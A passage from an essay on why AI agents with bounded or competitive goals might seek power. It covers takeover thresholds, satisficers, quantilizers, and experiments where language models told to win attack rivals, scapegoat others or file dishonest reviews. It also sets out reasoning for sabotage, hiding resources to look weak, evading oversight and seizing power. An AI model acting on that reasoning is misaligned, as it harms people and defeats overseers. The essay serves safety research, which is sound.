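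The size of the order doesn't matter. *Superintelligence 12*, a summary of one chapter of the book, gives the same argument for ten paperclips. Bostrom calls the result "infrastructure profusion", meaning that an AI turns most of the available resources into infrastructure for its goal, at people's expense. Matthew Rendall, whose 2026 post on the subject appears in EA Forum's *Instrumental convergence thesis*, calls the endless checking the "over-verification problem".

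The trading agent that has earned its 1,000 units may not be finished either, since it could keep auditing its account. If success is worth 1 to an agent and failure 0, maximising expected value means maximising the probability of success. One step in the argument about rivals was that this probability never reaches certainty, and that step applies equally to an agent with no rivals.

### What more confidence costs

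Suppose the counting agent starts with a 10% chance that its count is wrong. Each check misses a remaining error one time in ten, independently of the other checks, and the agent corrects any error it finds. The table compares this agent with one competing against a rival that has 10 units in the simplest Tullock contest (r = 1).

| Chance of success | Checks the counting agent needs | Units the competitor needs |
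|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0 | 90 |
| 99% | 1 | 990 |
| 99.9% | 2 | 9,990 |
| 99.9999% | 5 | 9,999,990 |

To add another nine to its probability of success, such as going from 99% to 99.9%, the counting agent needs one more check, while the competitor needs ten times as many resources. If a check used one unit, 100 units would reduce the chance of a wrong count to one in 10¹⁰¹, but a competitor with 100 units would still lose 9% of the time. Both agents can always gain something from more resources, but the counting agent very soon has almost nothing left to gain.

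An agent with rivals can also become very confident of success using few resources. In a logistic contest, each further nine of confidence takes a roughly fixed number of units. And the counting agent needs few resources only if its checks are independent, which they aren't in Bostrom's example of false memories. If there is a one-in-a-million chance that the agent's memory is faulty in a way that spoils every recount, no number of recounts will reduce the risk below one in a million. The agent would need a different kind of check, such as new sensors or separately designed computers. If each new kind took ten times as many resources as the last, confidence would require as many resources as it does in the Tullock contest.

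Rivalry would make a difference even if both kinds of goal took the same resources to pursue, because a rival can respond to extra effort with more of its own. A miscount doesn't become harder to find when an agent looks for it. Two counting agents with separate factories can both reach a 99.9999% chance of success. If two agents want to beat each other, at least one always has a 50% or lower chance of winning, whatever resources they use. With ten contestants, at least one has a chance of 10% or less. A contest therefore always leaves some agent with a lot to gain. A counting agent also gains nothing from a fire in the other agent's factory, unless the factories are connected.

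### How a bounded goal becomes competitive

The most common connection is probably a shared input, like the factory that had time for only one of two orders. Agents can create such a shortage by trying to be more certain of success, even when the tasks alone would not cause one. Suppose the only supplier has enough wire for 2.1 million paperclips. Two agents that need to make a million each have no conflict, but they do if each wants 10% extra wire in case of breakages.

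An online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book about the dangers of superintelligent AI, makes a similar point about people and chimpanzees in *Can the AI be satisfied to the point where it just leaves us alone?* People destroy chimpanzees' habitat without malice, because they want land and wood and enough of them care too little about chimpanzees to leave the forest alone. The supplement adds that an AI's wants could be limited and still enormous. An AI that needed only one solar system would start with Earth's resources.

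A bounded goal also becomes competitive if somebody can undo the result. In another of the supplement's examples, an AI wants only to paint a particular car red. It could spend extra energy making sure that the car is red, then build defences so that nobody can ever paint it blue. Suppose that somebody with 10 units of resources wants the car to be blue, and that the Tullock formula with r = 1 gives the AI's chance of stopping them. The AI now needs 990 units to be 99% sure of a red car, whereas a coat of paint and a couple of inspections might have been enough if nobody had opposed it. It would also gain from weakening the person who wants the car blue.

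An AI might guard against rivals that don't exist yet. The supplement suggests that it might see humanity as a threat because people could build a rival superintelligence, or that it might prepare for distant aliens who could arrive millions of years from now. Preparing for aliens would require the AI to care about the very distant future. Most tasks give it no reason to, but an instruction to keep something in place indefinitely would.

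Any rivalry has a much larger effect when the agent must maintain a result. To have a 99% chance of keeping a million paperclips intact for a century, an agent must reduce the risk of losing them to about 0.01% a year. If the only danger is accidental damage, and the risk without checks is 10% a year, three of the checks described earlier are enough. Against a thief who commits 10 units every year, the agent would need 99,990 units.

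An agent's principals, the people or organisations it works for, can also add competition. Suppose a company tells ten agents to make a million paperclips each, then keeps the three fastest and shuts down the rest. The instruction is absolute, but an agent that must keep running to finish its order has an instrumental reason to be among the first three. Even if the agents are indifferent to being shut down, if the company copies the winners, it would select for whatever put them ahead, including any tendency to hinder the others, much as evolution selects for spite in small populations. The company would avoid this by keeping every agent that meets a fixed standard.

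### When a bid for power is worth the risk

A bounded agent may always have a reason to want more resources and still have good reason not to seize them. Suppose a bid for power guarantees the agent's goal if it succeeds and makes the goal impossible if it fails. An agent that is already 99% sure of reaching its goal without the bid lowers its chances by making any bid with more than a 1% chance of failure. The table applies the same calculation to other agents.

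| Agent | Result without the bid | Result if the bid works | The bid pays if its chance of success exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting agent before further checks | 99% | 100% | 99% |
| Counting agent after four more checks | 99.9999% | 100% | 99.9999% |
| Competitor level with its rival | 50% | 100% | 50% |
| Competitor far behind | 5% | 100% | 5% |
| Agent that wants as many paperclips as possible | 1 million paperclips | 1 trillion paperclips | 0.0001% |

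The last agent has an absolute goal and no rival, but it would accept by far the worst odds because its goal has no maximum. A competitor that was 99% sure of winning would be exactly as cautious as the counting agent. So the bound makes an agent cautious, provided the agent can get close to the maximum by ordinary means. Every agent with an easy absolute task can do that, but the competitors in a contest can't all be close to certain of winning. An agent with a hard absolute task may not be able to get close either. If it has a 5% chance of filling its order by Friday, it has as much reason to gamble as a competitor that is far behind.

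The calculation also depends on how bad failure is. If a failed bid would lower the counting agent's chance of success from 99% to 90%, the agent would make any bid that had more than a 90% chance of working. If failure wouldn't lower its chance of success, it would make any bid that had some chance of working.

Deadlines can help. Gallow's milk-delivery agent, told to deliver as soon as possible, might start hoarding resources after the delivery to make sure that it had delivered the milk. If the instruction is to deliver within ten minutes, nothing it does after ten minutes can affect the result. A quota that starts again every year is less obviously safe, because the agent always has future quotas to meet. But a bid for power could provoke people into stopping next year's production, and after thousands of recounts, that is probably much more likely than an error in this year's count.

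Seizing power might also require an agent to build or become something it can't control. In *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence*, Gans models an AI with the goal of making paperclips that could allow more powerful capabilities to develop. Under certain designs for self-improvement, it may refrain, because those capabilities would pose the same control problem for it as AI poses for people and might deprive it of resources. This risk should deter a bounded agent more easily than an unbounded one. A bounded agent that is already 99% sure of success can gain at most one percentage point by seizing power, so a 2% chance of losing control to its own creation would outweigh the benefit.

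### When taking power is nearly free

These reasons for caution all depend on a bid for power being risky. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes about AI risk, thinks discussions of instrumental convergence have often neglected this. He compares an AI's best plan for seizing power with its best alternative by asking how satisfied it would be with the alternative, how much it wants the power, how much it objects to the steps along the way, and how much it would mind failing. He illustrates this with an employee who could steal $10 million from her company but has a 50% chance of failing or getting caught. Whether she tries depends on how much she likes her job, how she feels about lying, and how useful the money would be.

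Carlsmith argues that the classic case for expecting a takeover avoids most of these questions by assuming that the AI could take over the world very easily and in many different ways. The AI then has little reason to worry about failure, and if it objects to one route, such as lying, it can probably find another. The only remaining question is whether it would be at least slightly better off having taken over, and Bostrom's paperclip agent would take over for even a tiny gain in confidence.

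This reply is correct but incomplete. If an agent sees a one-in-a-million chance that its count is wrong, and a takeover would remove that doubt with only a one-in-ten-million chance of failing, the takeover improves its chance of meeting its goal. A bounded goal protects people only while the risk of a failed takeover is greater than the doubt that a takeover would remove.

Greater ability should reduce both the agent's doubt and the risk that a takeover fails, but it isn't obvious which would fall faster. If each independent check cuts the doubt tenfold, while each tenfold cut in the risk takes ten times the resources to overcome people who resist, the doubt would become negligible long before the risk did. But if all the checks share a flaw, the doubt stops falling while the risk may continue to fall. If the risk fell below the doubt, the agent would have a motive to take over, as long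 as it expected the extra resources to help with that particular flaw.

Carlsmith finds it "disturbingly plausible" that the first superintelligent agent, meaning one vastly more capable than people at everything, could easily take over if AI progress were extremely fast. He doesn't think this is obvious, because many slightly weaker AIs would already exist and people could have used them to improve security and monitoring. Like Tarsney's general argument for power-seeking, the reply about tiny gains is therefore strongest for a single dominant AI and much weaker for an agent among many others of similar strength. A competitor that is level with its rival, however, has half the prize to gain, so its incentive doesn't depend on takeover requiring almost no effort or risk.

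### Whether other goals would outweigh a tiny gain

A tiny gain is enough to make an agent seek power only if nothing else it cares about weighs against doing so. Thorstad's point that an agent may also weigh other goals is about agents in general, but it is particularly strong for agents with bounded goals.

Suppose an agent values completing its order at 1,000,000 and the disempowerment of humanity at −10, which is a very low weight. If it is already 99.9999% sure that it has completed the order, becoming certain would add only 1 in expected value. That is less than the 10 it would lose by disempowering humanity, so it would leave humanity alone. A competitor that values winning at 1,000,000 and has a 50% chance of winning would gain 500,000 by making victory certain, so the same −10 would make no practical difference.

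Thorstad describes two kinds of misalignment serious enough to support the argument for catastrophe. In "catastrophic underweighting", an agent cares far too little about human disempowerment. In "rapid swamping", it cares so much about some achievable goal that enough success would outweigh the harm. Ordinary misalignment needn't involve either. An AI that cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea would be misaligned but wouldn't threaten anyone. An agent whose goal has no maximum is especially prone to swamping, because another trillion paperclips can always be worth more to it than the harm, whereas a bounded goal limits how much it can gain.

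The supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* draws the opposite conclusion from the fact that agents have many goals, treating the whole set of preferences as insatiable if even one of them is. People want a limited amount of oxygen, but they also want to improve the world, and they could keep doing that for a very long time. The more complicated an AI's goals are, the more likely at least one will be impossible to satisfy fully.

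Both arguments can be right, because they concern different additional goals. A goal that gives the counting agent a reason not to harm people restrains it, while a goal that can always use more resources gives it a reason to keep acquiring them even though its counting task is bounded. Adding goals at random would therefore offer little reassurance. The outcome depends on which goals training produces, and a developer who asks for a bounded goal may not get one. Thorstad describes an agent that learned to open chests with keys, then collected keys and ignored the chests in places where keys were plentiful. Another learned to chop down trees as fast as possible where there were many, and caused deforestation elsewhere.

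Thorstad replies that these were very simple systems, and that language models trained on a vast range of text understand instructions and morality far better. He thinks the range of likely mistakes narrows as systems become more capable and experience more varied environments. That makes crude errors about keys less likely, but an agent can understand why a goal is wrong and still give it significant weight. For example, it could explain why it shouldn't seize a factory and still be motivated to do so.

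### Paying an agent to stay satisfied

Developers could also try to raise the value of cooperation. Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* proposes giving AIs most of the things they want that take few resources to provide, such as a high score for each task, as long as nobody catches them undermining human control. If an AI already gets 99% of the value it could gain from a takeover, it has very little reason to risk one.

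The AI's trust in its developers matters as much as what they give it. Redwood Research reasons that an AI whose only preferences take few resources to satisfy won't attempt a takeover unless its chance of success exceeds 0.99 times its confidence that the developers will keep satisfying those preferences. That threshold is 99% if the AI is completely confident in the developers, and 49.5% if it thinks they are only 50% likely to continue.

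Redwood Research identifies two other ways that paying an AI could fail. The AI may be nearly certain that it can take over, or it may also have ambitious preferences that take a lot of resources to satisfy. In the second case, payment could be counterproductive. If 90% of an AI's motives take few resources to satisfy and 10% are ambitious, satisfying the first group may leave the AI acting mainly on the second, although it would still lose its payments if somebody caught it. Finding out what an AI wants is also difficult. When the post's author tried a procedure for this on Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier Anthropic model, it generally denied having preferences of its own. In one of two attempts, it reluctantly chose a donation to charity.

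A desire to beat other agents is poorly suited to this kind of reward. A developer can give a hundred agents a perfect score each, but if they all want to win the same contest, it can satisfy only one of them.

### Limiting abilities instead of goals

A 2025 proposal called Bounded AI would restrict what a system can do, whatever its goal. The system would be very capable in one area but too weak in others to cause a catastrophe. Its effects would stay inside that area, and people could interrupt them. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, already comes close. It is extremely useful to biologists and cannot manipulate anyone.

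Limits on an agent's abilities work well with a bounded goal because they make a bid for power more likely to fail. An agent that is 99% sure of success without a bid for power would be deterred by a 2% chance that the bid fails, while a competitor with a 5% chance of winning without one would be deterred only if bids failed more than 95% of the time.

It is much less clear whether useful abilities can be separated from dangerous ones. People who are good at one kind of mental task tend to be good at others, and the same could be true of AI. Supporters of the proposal point to people with high general intelligence who have severe difficulty with arithmetic or reading, and to the uneven abilities of language models in early 2025, but they didn't know how long that unevenness would last. In some areas the helpful and harmful abilities are almost the same. The proposal excludes areas where the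 possible harm is large and people understand too little to contain it, such as the automation of AI safety research as a whole.

"Tool AI" would answer questions and leave all action to people. An older objection to it is that a sufficiently capable tool with its own goal would have reason to become an agent, since acting in the world helps with most goals. Bounded AI reduces this problem by letting a system act within a narrow area, but it works only if the system is too weak to remove its own limits. Developers would also have to accept those limits while competing with each other. Even if bounded systems provided most of the benefits, a company that wanted to stay ahead could still gain from building a stronger one.

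## Stopping once success is likely enough

An agent that maximises its chance of success has a reason to continue as long as any doubt remains, which is why Bostrom's counting agent never stops checking. An obvious remedy is to give the agent a success threshold, a probability of success at which it should stop trying to improve its chances. With a threshold of 90%, the trading agent would work until it had a 90% chance of finishing the month ahead of its rival, then stop.

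Such an agent is a satisficer, which accepts any option that reaches a set level instead of looking for the best one. The economist Herbert Simon introduced the idea in the 1950s to describe how people make decisions.

### What "stop at 90%" leaves open

The designer has to decide whose estimate of the chance of success the instruction uses. The agent can reach the threshold by becoming overconfident if its own estimate counts, or by persuading its operator if the operator's does.

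The designer also has to decide when the agent checks the estimate and what it does if the chance later falls. If the trading agent stops at 90% and never checks again, its rival can overtake it in the remaining two weeks. If it checks every day and goes back to work whenever its chance has dropped, it has to defend its position until the month ends. An agent required to keep its estimate from ever falling below 90% could blind itself or switch itself off on reaching the threshold, because no new information could then lower the estimate. A participant makes this point in the discussion of Stuart Armstrong's *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (2011), a post on the forum LessWrong.

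Several plans may be likely enough to succeed. Careful trading might give the agent a 92% chance of winning, and cutting off the power to its rival's office might give it 97%. A satisficer has no reason to prefer either plan, so it may take whichever it thinks of first.

### Whether satisficers turn into maximisers

In Armstrong's example, a satisficer values each paperclip equally and wants to expect at least nine. It is content once it is 90% sure that it has made ten, so it neither makes more nor keeps recounting them. But he argues that if it can rewrite itself, it has an easy way to reach its target, which is to become a maximiser:

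1. A maximiser always makes the decision with the highest expected value, and a satisficer sometimes makes a worse one. The expected number of paperclips is therefore at least as high with a maximiser as with an otherwise identical satisficer.
2. If the satisficer has a plan that reaches its target, turning itself into a maximiser and letting that carry out the plan will reach the target too.
3. If the plan is complicated and rewriting itself is simple, rewriting is the easier route.

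Armstrong concludes that satisficers are probably as dangerous as maximisers unless their designers rule out every version of this move. He makes an exception for cases where other agents penalise maximisers.

The argument shows that a satisficer could accept becoming a maximiser, but not that it would prefer to. If it already expects to reach its target, it gains nothing by changing. A commenter, BruceyB, answered with a case where only a maximiser reaches the target. Sally, a satisficer who wants to expect nine paperclips, enters a game show that begins with a coin toss. If she loses the toss, she gets eight paperclips. If she wins, the host offers her nine, and she gets ten if she turns those down. Sally knows she would accept the nine, so she expects only 8.5 on average. As a maximiser she would hold out for ten and expect nine on average, so she rewrites herself before the toss.

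Sally has this problem because she judges each decision separately. If she chose a complete strategy in advance, she could decide to refuse the nine paperclips and would not need to rewrite herself. In this game she would still behave exactly like a maximiser, since only the best strategy reaches her target. With an easier target, she could choose among several strategies.

Other commenters thought Armstrong should have limited the value of paperclips instead of their expected number. His satisficer would accept a 1 in 10¹⁰⁰ chance of making 10¹⁰¹ paperclips, because the expected number is ten. An agent that gave no value to paperclips beyond the ninth would reject this gamble in favour of reliably making nine. But that agent is a maximiser with a bounded goal, like the counting agent, and would always prefer a higher chance of making nine. Armstrong agreed that the two designs differ and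 thought the rest of the dispute was about words.

In a contest, only a limit on the probability of winning makes the agent stop trying to raise its chance of winning. If a win is worth 1 and a loss 0, capping the value of any outcome at 0.9 makes a win worth 0.9, but the agent still does best by making a win as likely as possible.

A satisficer that never changes its own code could still build a maximiser to help it, and the helper might not stop at the satisficer's threshold. In *Not all non-maximisers become maximisers* (2017), Armstrong later described a design that avoids at least the direct route to maximising. It aims to keep its expected result between two limits, and becoming a maximiser could take it above the upper one. He didn't think the design was directly useful, and it behaves oddly. For example, it may prefer not to learn something in case the information takes its expected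 result outside the limits. In a contest, an agent with an upper limit of 95% on its chance of winning would have to give up part of its lead if that chance reached 99%.

Choosing at random among adequate plans doesn't remove the tendency towards power either. Turner and Tadepalli's *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) extends the power-seeking theorems to cover satisficers of this kind. In the earlier fork, there is one end state on the left and three on the right, with rewards of 0.9, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1 in some order. An agent that picks at random among the end states worth at least 0.3 finds the left-hand one acceptable in 18 of the 24 arrangements, and in those it picks it a third of the time. Across all the arrangements, it therefore goes right three quarters of the time, as a maximiser does.

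### Quantilizers

A designer can instead favour plans that resemble what people already do. Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed an agent called a quantilizer. It starts from a base distribution, such as the plans people would use and how often they would use them. It ranks these plans by expected result and picks one at random from, say, the top 10%, with more common plans more likely to be picked.

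This puts a limit on the expected harm. Let D(a) be the probability of plan a in the base distribution, and let q be the share from which the quantilizer picks. The selected plans had a total probability of q and now have a total probability of 1, so each becomes at most 1/q times as likely as before, while the rest drop to zero. The quantilizer's probability of choosing a plan, Q(a), therefore satisfies

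Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q.

If plan a does harm c(a), which is never negative, multiplying both sides by c(a) and adding up over all plans gives

expected harm from the quantilizer ≤ (1/q) × expected harm from the base distribution.

A quantilizer that picks from the top 10% causes at most ten times the expected harm of the base distribution, and one that picks from the top 1% causes at most a hundred times. If one human trading plan in 10,000 would crash the market, the first quantilizer would choose such a plan at most one time in 1,000. According to MIRI's *New paper* (2015), no other strategy with the same limit on harm has a better expected result. A quantilizer may also avoid handing its decisions to a maximiser, as long as people rarely do so.

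The limit offers less protection in contests where people already behave badly. Suppose 5% of human competitors sabotage their rivals, and sabotage works so well that the saboteurs' plans all rank in the top 10%. A quantilizer picking at random from that 10% would commit sabotage half the time.

MIRI also reports that quantilizers do badly in repeated games. Suppose taking over a market requires ten steps, and people independently take the necessary action at each step 10% of the time. They would complete all ten steps once in ten billion attempts. If the necessary action is the best-ranked one each time, an agent that picks from the top 10% at every step will always complete all ten. Picking once from the top 10% of whole ten-step plans would reduce the chance of this to at most one in a billion, but the number of possible plans grows so quickly with their length that choosing among whole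 plans soon becomes impractical.

Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, tested the idea in three simulated environments where the stated reward differed from what the designer wanted. Maximisers exploited the difference each time. A car rewarded for moving right stayed on the right-hand hill instead of going to the finish, a robot rewarded for leaning forward fell over, and a pinball player trapped the ball between two bumpers to keep scoring. In all three, quantilizers trained on the best-scoring human demonstrations came closer than the maximisers to what the designer wanted.

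Quantilizers did less well against an agent that imitated all the demonstrations. A quantilizer trained on the top 1% clearly beat the imitator with the robot, but quantilizers did somewhat worse than the imitator in the other two environments. Pinball was the only environment where the theory guaranteed a minimum level of performance, yet quantilizers did best with the robot. Carey suggests that practice might fall short of the theory because the quantilizers saw only a sample of human behaviour and because they imitated it imperfectly.

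### Agents that aim for a range

Jobst Heitzig and others in the SatisfIA project want to avoid maximising altogether. *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer and colleagues, 2024) describes an agent whose goal is an "aspiration", a range within which its expected results should fall. An aspiration can cover several quantities at once, such as buying ten pieces of fruit for at most 1 euro each.

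At each step, the agent works out which expected results would still be possible after each action. It chooses partly for other reasons, such as safety, and sometimes takes a different action to keep the average on target. Suppose it should make ten parts on average, its preferred cautious action would lead to eight, and another action would lead to sixteen. It can choose the cautious action three quarters of the time and the other a quarter of the time. After choosing the cautious action, it aims for eight parts and doesn't try to make up the other two.

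The same method determines what the agent does when its chance of success falls. An agent aiming for a 90% chance of winning might plan to accept 82% after bad luck and 98% after equally likely good luck, so it doesn't have to get back to 90% whenever something goes wrong. It could also handle Sally's game without rewriting itself, by planning to hold out for ten paperclips if it wins the toss.

Dima and colleagues suggest several safety criteria for choosing among adequate actions. One is how unpredictable the agent could make its environment from a given position, whether deliberately or through a malfunction; avoiding positions where it could cause great disorder is loosely related to avoiding power. Another is how far the agent departs from a default, such as the way people usually do the task. The researchers advise against minimising any of these measures, since that would be another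 form of extreme optimisation. Instead, they have the agent choose at random and use the measures to make safer actions more likely.

The agent can also aim for probabilities, such as at least a 90% chance of winning and at most a 0.1% chance of crashing the market. The algorithm guarantees both if some course of action can achieve them and the agent has an accurate model of its environment.

These conditions are hard to meet. The project's *Aspiration-based designs 1: Informal introduction* (2024) assumes that programmers write the decision procedure by hand, which rules out agents that decide with a single large neural network. It also acknowledges that an aspiration-based agent might get others to maximise for it, but leaves this problem outside the project's scope. In a contest, an accurate model has to include how the rival will react. If two rivals are each guaranteed a 90% chance of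 winning, at least one of them has a wrong model.

### Two agents that both want 90%

In any contest between two rivals, their chances of winning add up to 100%, whatever formula links resources to winning, so at most one of them can have a 90% chance.

In a Tullock contest with r = 1, an agent has a 90% chance of winning when it holds nine times its rival's resources. If both agents want that chance and one has 1 unit, the other needs 9, the first then needs 81, and the other needs 729. This is like a Richardson arms race in which each country wants nine times its neighbour's arms. The table shows the same race for other thresholds when each agent has a budget of 1,000 units.

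| Threshold of both agents | Times the rival's stock needed | Stocks after successive replies | Replies the budgets allow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 1, 1 | no further replies needed |
| 51% | 1.04 | 1, 1.04, 1.08, 1.13 … | 172 |
| 60% | 1.5 | 1, 1.5, 2.25, 3.4 … | 17 |
| 90% | 9 | 1, 9, 81, 729 | 3 |
| 99% | 99 | 1, 99 | 1 |

Lowering the threshold from 90% to 51% slows the race, but it still ends only when the budgets run out. In a logistic contest with k = 0.04, a 90% chance of winning requires a lead of about 55 units, so each agent responds by building its stock to about 55 units more than its rival's, rather than nine times as much. Both agents still can't reach the threshold at the same time.

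When agents have a limited budget, the outcome depends on what they do if they can't reach the threshold. With 81 units against 729, an agent would need 6,561 for a 90% chance of winning, but its budget allows only 1,000. If it gets as close as it can, it acquires all 1,000 and raises its chance to 58%. Its rival then does the same, and each has a 50% chance, as if both had set out to maximise their chance of winning. If the agent gives up instead, the race ends at 81 against 729. But then an agent that starts by acquiring 112 units can end the race immediately, because its rival would need 1,008, which is over the budget. Telling agents to give up when the threshold is out of reach therefore rewards them for acquiring more resources at the start.

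Agents that take costs into account may stop sooner. If winning is worth 1,000 and each unit costs 1, holding 729 units for a 90% chance of winning gives an expected profit of 171. Holding 6,561 units for the same chance would give an expected loss of 5,661.

A stricter threshold makes sabotage more attractive relative to acquisition. If an agent has 90 units and its rival has 30, the agent can reach a 90% chance of success by acquiring 180 more units or by destroying 20 of its rival's, a ninth as many. To reach 99%, it would have to acquire 2,880 units or destroy about 29, one ninety-ninth as many.

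The threshold works much better if only one side has it. Against a rival that stays at 10 units, the agent stops at 90. If the rival instead maximises its own payoff in a contest for a prize of 100, the agent settles at 81 units and the rival at 9, because spending more wouldn't benefit the rival and the agent already has its 90% chance of winning. An agent with a budget of 200 that cared only about winning would have spent it all.

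Two agents with 90% thresholds can also both stop if each underestimates the other. Each therefore has a reason to look weak. If an agent with 110 units hides 100 of them, its rival will stop at 90 units, believing that it has a 90% chance of winning when it actually has 45%.

### When everyone's threshold can be met

Wireless network engineers face a similar problem, because a stronger signal from one device can drown out another. *A New Theoretical Evaluation Framework for Satisfaction Equilibria in Wireless Networks* (2018) considers two devices that each need a certain multiple of the other's signal strength, plus enough to overcome background noise. Both can get through only if the product of the two multiples is less than 1. For example, if each needs half the other's strength plus 1 unit, both succeed at 2 units. If each needs twice the other's strength, no combination of signal strengths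 lets both succeed.

The same calculation applies to the Tullock contest, where an agent with threshold p needs at least p/(1 − p) times its rival's resources. Two agents with thresholds p₁ and p₂ can both meet them if the product of these multiples is at most 1, which happens exactly when p₁ + p₂ is at most 1. A product of exactly 1 is acceptable here because there is no background noise. Thresholds of 90% and 10% are therefore compatible, but two thresholds of 90% are not, because each agent would need 9 times the other's resources, giving a product of 81.

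However many contestants there are, they can all meet their thresholds only if the thresholds add up to no more than 100%. Ten agents with the same threshold can all meet it only if it is no higher than 10%, the chance each would have if they were all equal and none made extra effort.

Absolute tasks have no such limit, unless the agents need the same scarce input. If ten agents each have to deliver their own ten parts, they can all reach a 99% chance of success. If their failures are independent, all ten succeed about 90% of the time.

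An outcome in which every agent reaches its threshold is a satisfaction equilibrium. *Bayesian Rationality in Satisfaction Games* (2023) also describes a weaker version, in which some agents fall short but none of them could reach its threshold by changing only its own action. The contest that stops at 81 units against 729 is an example of the weaker version. *Quality-Of-Service Provisioning in Decentralized Networks* (2011) shows that even when all agents could reach their thresholds at once, agents that care only about reaching their own can get stuck at a Nash equilibrium where some fall short.

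### Ways to end the race

The most direct fix is for each agent to accept a larger chance of losing. Suppose both agents stop once they have a 40% chance of winning, so each needs only two thirds of the other's resources. If they start with 90 units against 10, the weaker agent increases its stock to 60 and both are satisfied. The race doesn't restart unless they overestimate each other's resources by more than 50%. With thresholds of exactly 50%, any overestimate by both agents keeps the race going. If each overestimates the other by 10%, for example, every reply is 10% larger than the last.

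The drawback is that neither operator can count on winning, and winning is presumably why they entered the contest. Restraint by only one agent may also fail to stop the buildup. If one agent stops at a 40% chance of winning and the other at 90%, their stocks grow sixfold with every pair of replies.

A budget cap limits an agent's spending even if its rival has no cap. An agent might stop when it has a 90% chance of winning or has spent 100 units, whichever comes first. Two such agents never spend more than 200 units between them, but neither is guaranteed a 90% chance of winning. Against a rival that spends 900 units, the capped agent wins only 10% of the time. It also has a reason to seek resources that don't count toward the cap, such as computing time that someone else pays for.

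In the discussion of Armstrong's post, one commenter called limits on time and resources a prudent precaution, while another objected that an AI with such limits couldn't help people enough. If competing operators choose the limits and each wants a 90% chance of winning, the limits will rise from 1 to 9 to 81, just as the agents' stocks did. Someone outside the contest therefore has to set them, as sports leagues do when they restrict what teams may spend on players.

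Operators could also limit the means an agent may use, for example by forbidding sabotage, theft and deception. All contestants can obey such rules at once. Two traders can each have a 99.9% chance of never sabotaging the other, because one trader's restraint doesn't make the other's any harder. But if honest trading gives an agent at most a 70% chance of winning, it can't obey the rules and also reach a 90% threshold, so the designer has to decide which requirement to relax. If the rules take priority, the agent will lose some contests to less scrupulous rivals. The rules may also miss something harmful, such as buying up computing time to keep it from a rival. And they don't limit how much an agent does by permitted means, so two honest traders could still spend everything they have.

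A threshold on effort avoids the race because it leaves the rival out of the instruction. An agent told to do ten hours of careful work and then stop has an absolute goal, which any number of agents can achieve. But it may stop when one more hour would have won the contest, or keep working for hours after the result is certain. The limit must also replace the goal of winning, because an agent that still aims to win within ten hours has a reason to use them for whatever helps most, including sabotage.

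## Experiments in which language models are told to win

An agent that wants to win has reasons to gather resources and harm its rivals, but a language model told to win may not act on those reasons. An experimenter could test this by giving the same model the same task twice, telling it once to do the task well and once to beat somebody at it. If the opponent, the stakes or the rules also changed, they could explain any difference in its behavior. Payne's crisis games had this problem, because the scenario changed along with the deadline.

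### Debates with a single winner

*The Hunger Game Debate* (Ma, Ma and colleagues, 2025) came fairly close to this design. Four language models debated a question over several rounds, and in each round every model read all the earlier proposals and wrote a new one. In one version, the instructions also told the models that the debate was a zero-sum game with one winner, that a model could win only if an evaluator adopted its proposal, and that the loser would receive nothing and be "removed from the platform". The models were Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4, which newer models have since overtaken.

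Another language model scored the debaters on boasting, attacks on others, inflammatory language and flattery, and the average of the four scores was the measure of competitive behaviour. The researchers measured quality as the share of correct answers on factual search questions. On open-ended tasks they used "factuality", a score from 0 to 1 for how well web search results supported the claims.

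| Measure | Ordinary debate | One winner | One winner and a fair judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competitive behaviour, persuasive essays | 0.27 | 1.18 | 0.71 |
| Competitive behaviour, research proposals | 0.25 | 1.15 | 0.55 |
| Competitive behaviour, factual search | 0.07 | 0.19 | 0.08 |
| Factuality, persuasive essays | 0.50 | 0.26 | 0.36 |
| Factuality, research proposals | 0.28 | 0.10 | 0.21 |
| Accuracy, factual search | 0.24 | 0.20 | 0.10 |

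The added instructions had a large effect on the open-ended tasks. In the persuasive essays, boasting, inflammatory language and attacks all rose steeply, while flattery fell slightly. The effect on factual search was much smaller, perhaps because boasting helps little when a question has a correct answer. The drop in search accuracy, from 0.24 to 0.20, is less certain than the drops in factuality. A group of ten models under the same competitive instructions scored 0.23, but it included other models, so the scores aren't directly comparable.

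The main difficulty is that the instructions introduced a rival and a threat of removal together. An agent with an absolute goal may also compete if losing means it can't continue, as with the paperclip agents whose company keeps only the three fastest. Two more versions of the debate would separate these motives: one with a winner but no removal, and one that removes any model below a fixed standard, regardless of how the others perform. The threat of removal could account for much of the effect, since a similar threat increased harmful choices in the meme tournament.

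The competitive prompt also told the models that their "first priority" was to complete the task. The experiment therefore compares doing a task with doing the same task while also trying to win and stay on the platform, so it doesn't test models whose only goal is to maximize their probability of winning.

In another version, the debaters voted on the worst proposal and the loser was actually removed. Competitive behaviour in the persuasive essays averaged about 0.70, well below the 1.18 that the threat alone produced. Ma and colleagues think that peer review draws attention back to the quality of the proposals. Debaters also have a reason not to antagonise rivals who can vote them out, much as the weakest man in the three-way duel survives because he isn't worth shooting at. But the debaters didn't show the same restraint when they voted. Over three rounds, the score for scapegoating, which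 means deliberately judging others harshly to save oneself, rose from 0.08 to 0.42.

A fair judge that scored each proposal and suggested improvements also reduced competitive behaviour. On the open-ended tasks, though, this behaviour was still more than twice as high as in ordinary debates. Factuality partly recovered, but accuracy on factual search fell from 0.20 to 0.10. The researchers suggest that the judge made the debaters converge and discouraged the guesses they needed to find obscure answers. A judge that always favoured the same debater led to more flattery.

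All these scores measure what the models wrote about themselves and each other. The definition of aggressiveness includes presenting a rival's idea as incomplete or inferior, which is hard to avoid if only one proposal can win. The experiment shows that a few sentences about competition can change how models argue and make their claims less reliable, but the models had no opportunity to accumulate resources.

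### Sabotage in a peer-review game

In *When Reviews Gate Access*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) gave language models a direct way to hurt their competitors. Fifty agents submitted papers to a simulated academic conference and reviewed each other's work over ten rounds. The conference accepted the 27% of papers with the highest average scores. A reviewer could report its honest score for a rival's paper or a score two levels lower. A dishonest review had a 1% chance of an audit, which led to a two-round suspension.

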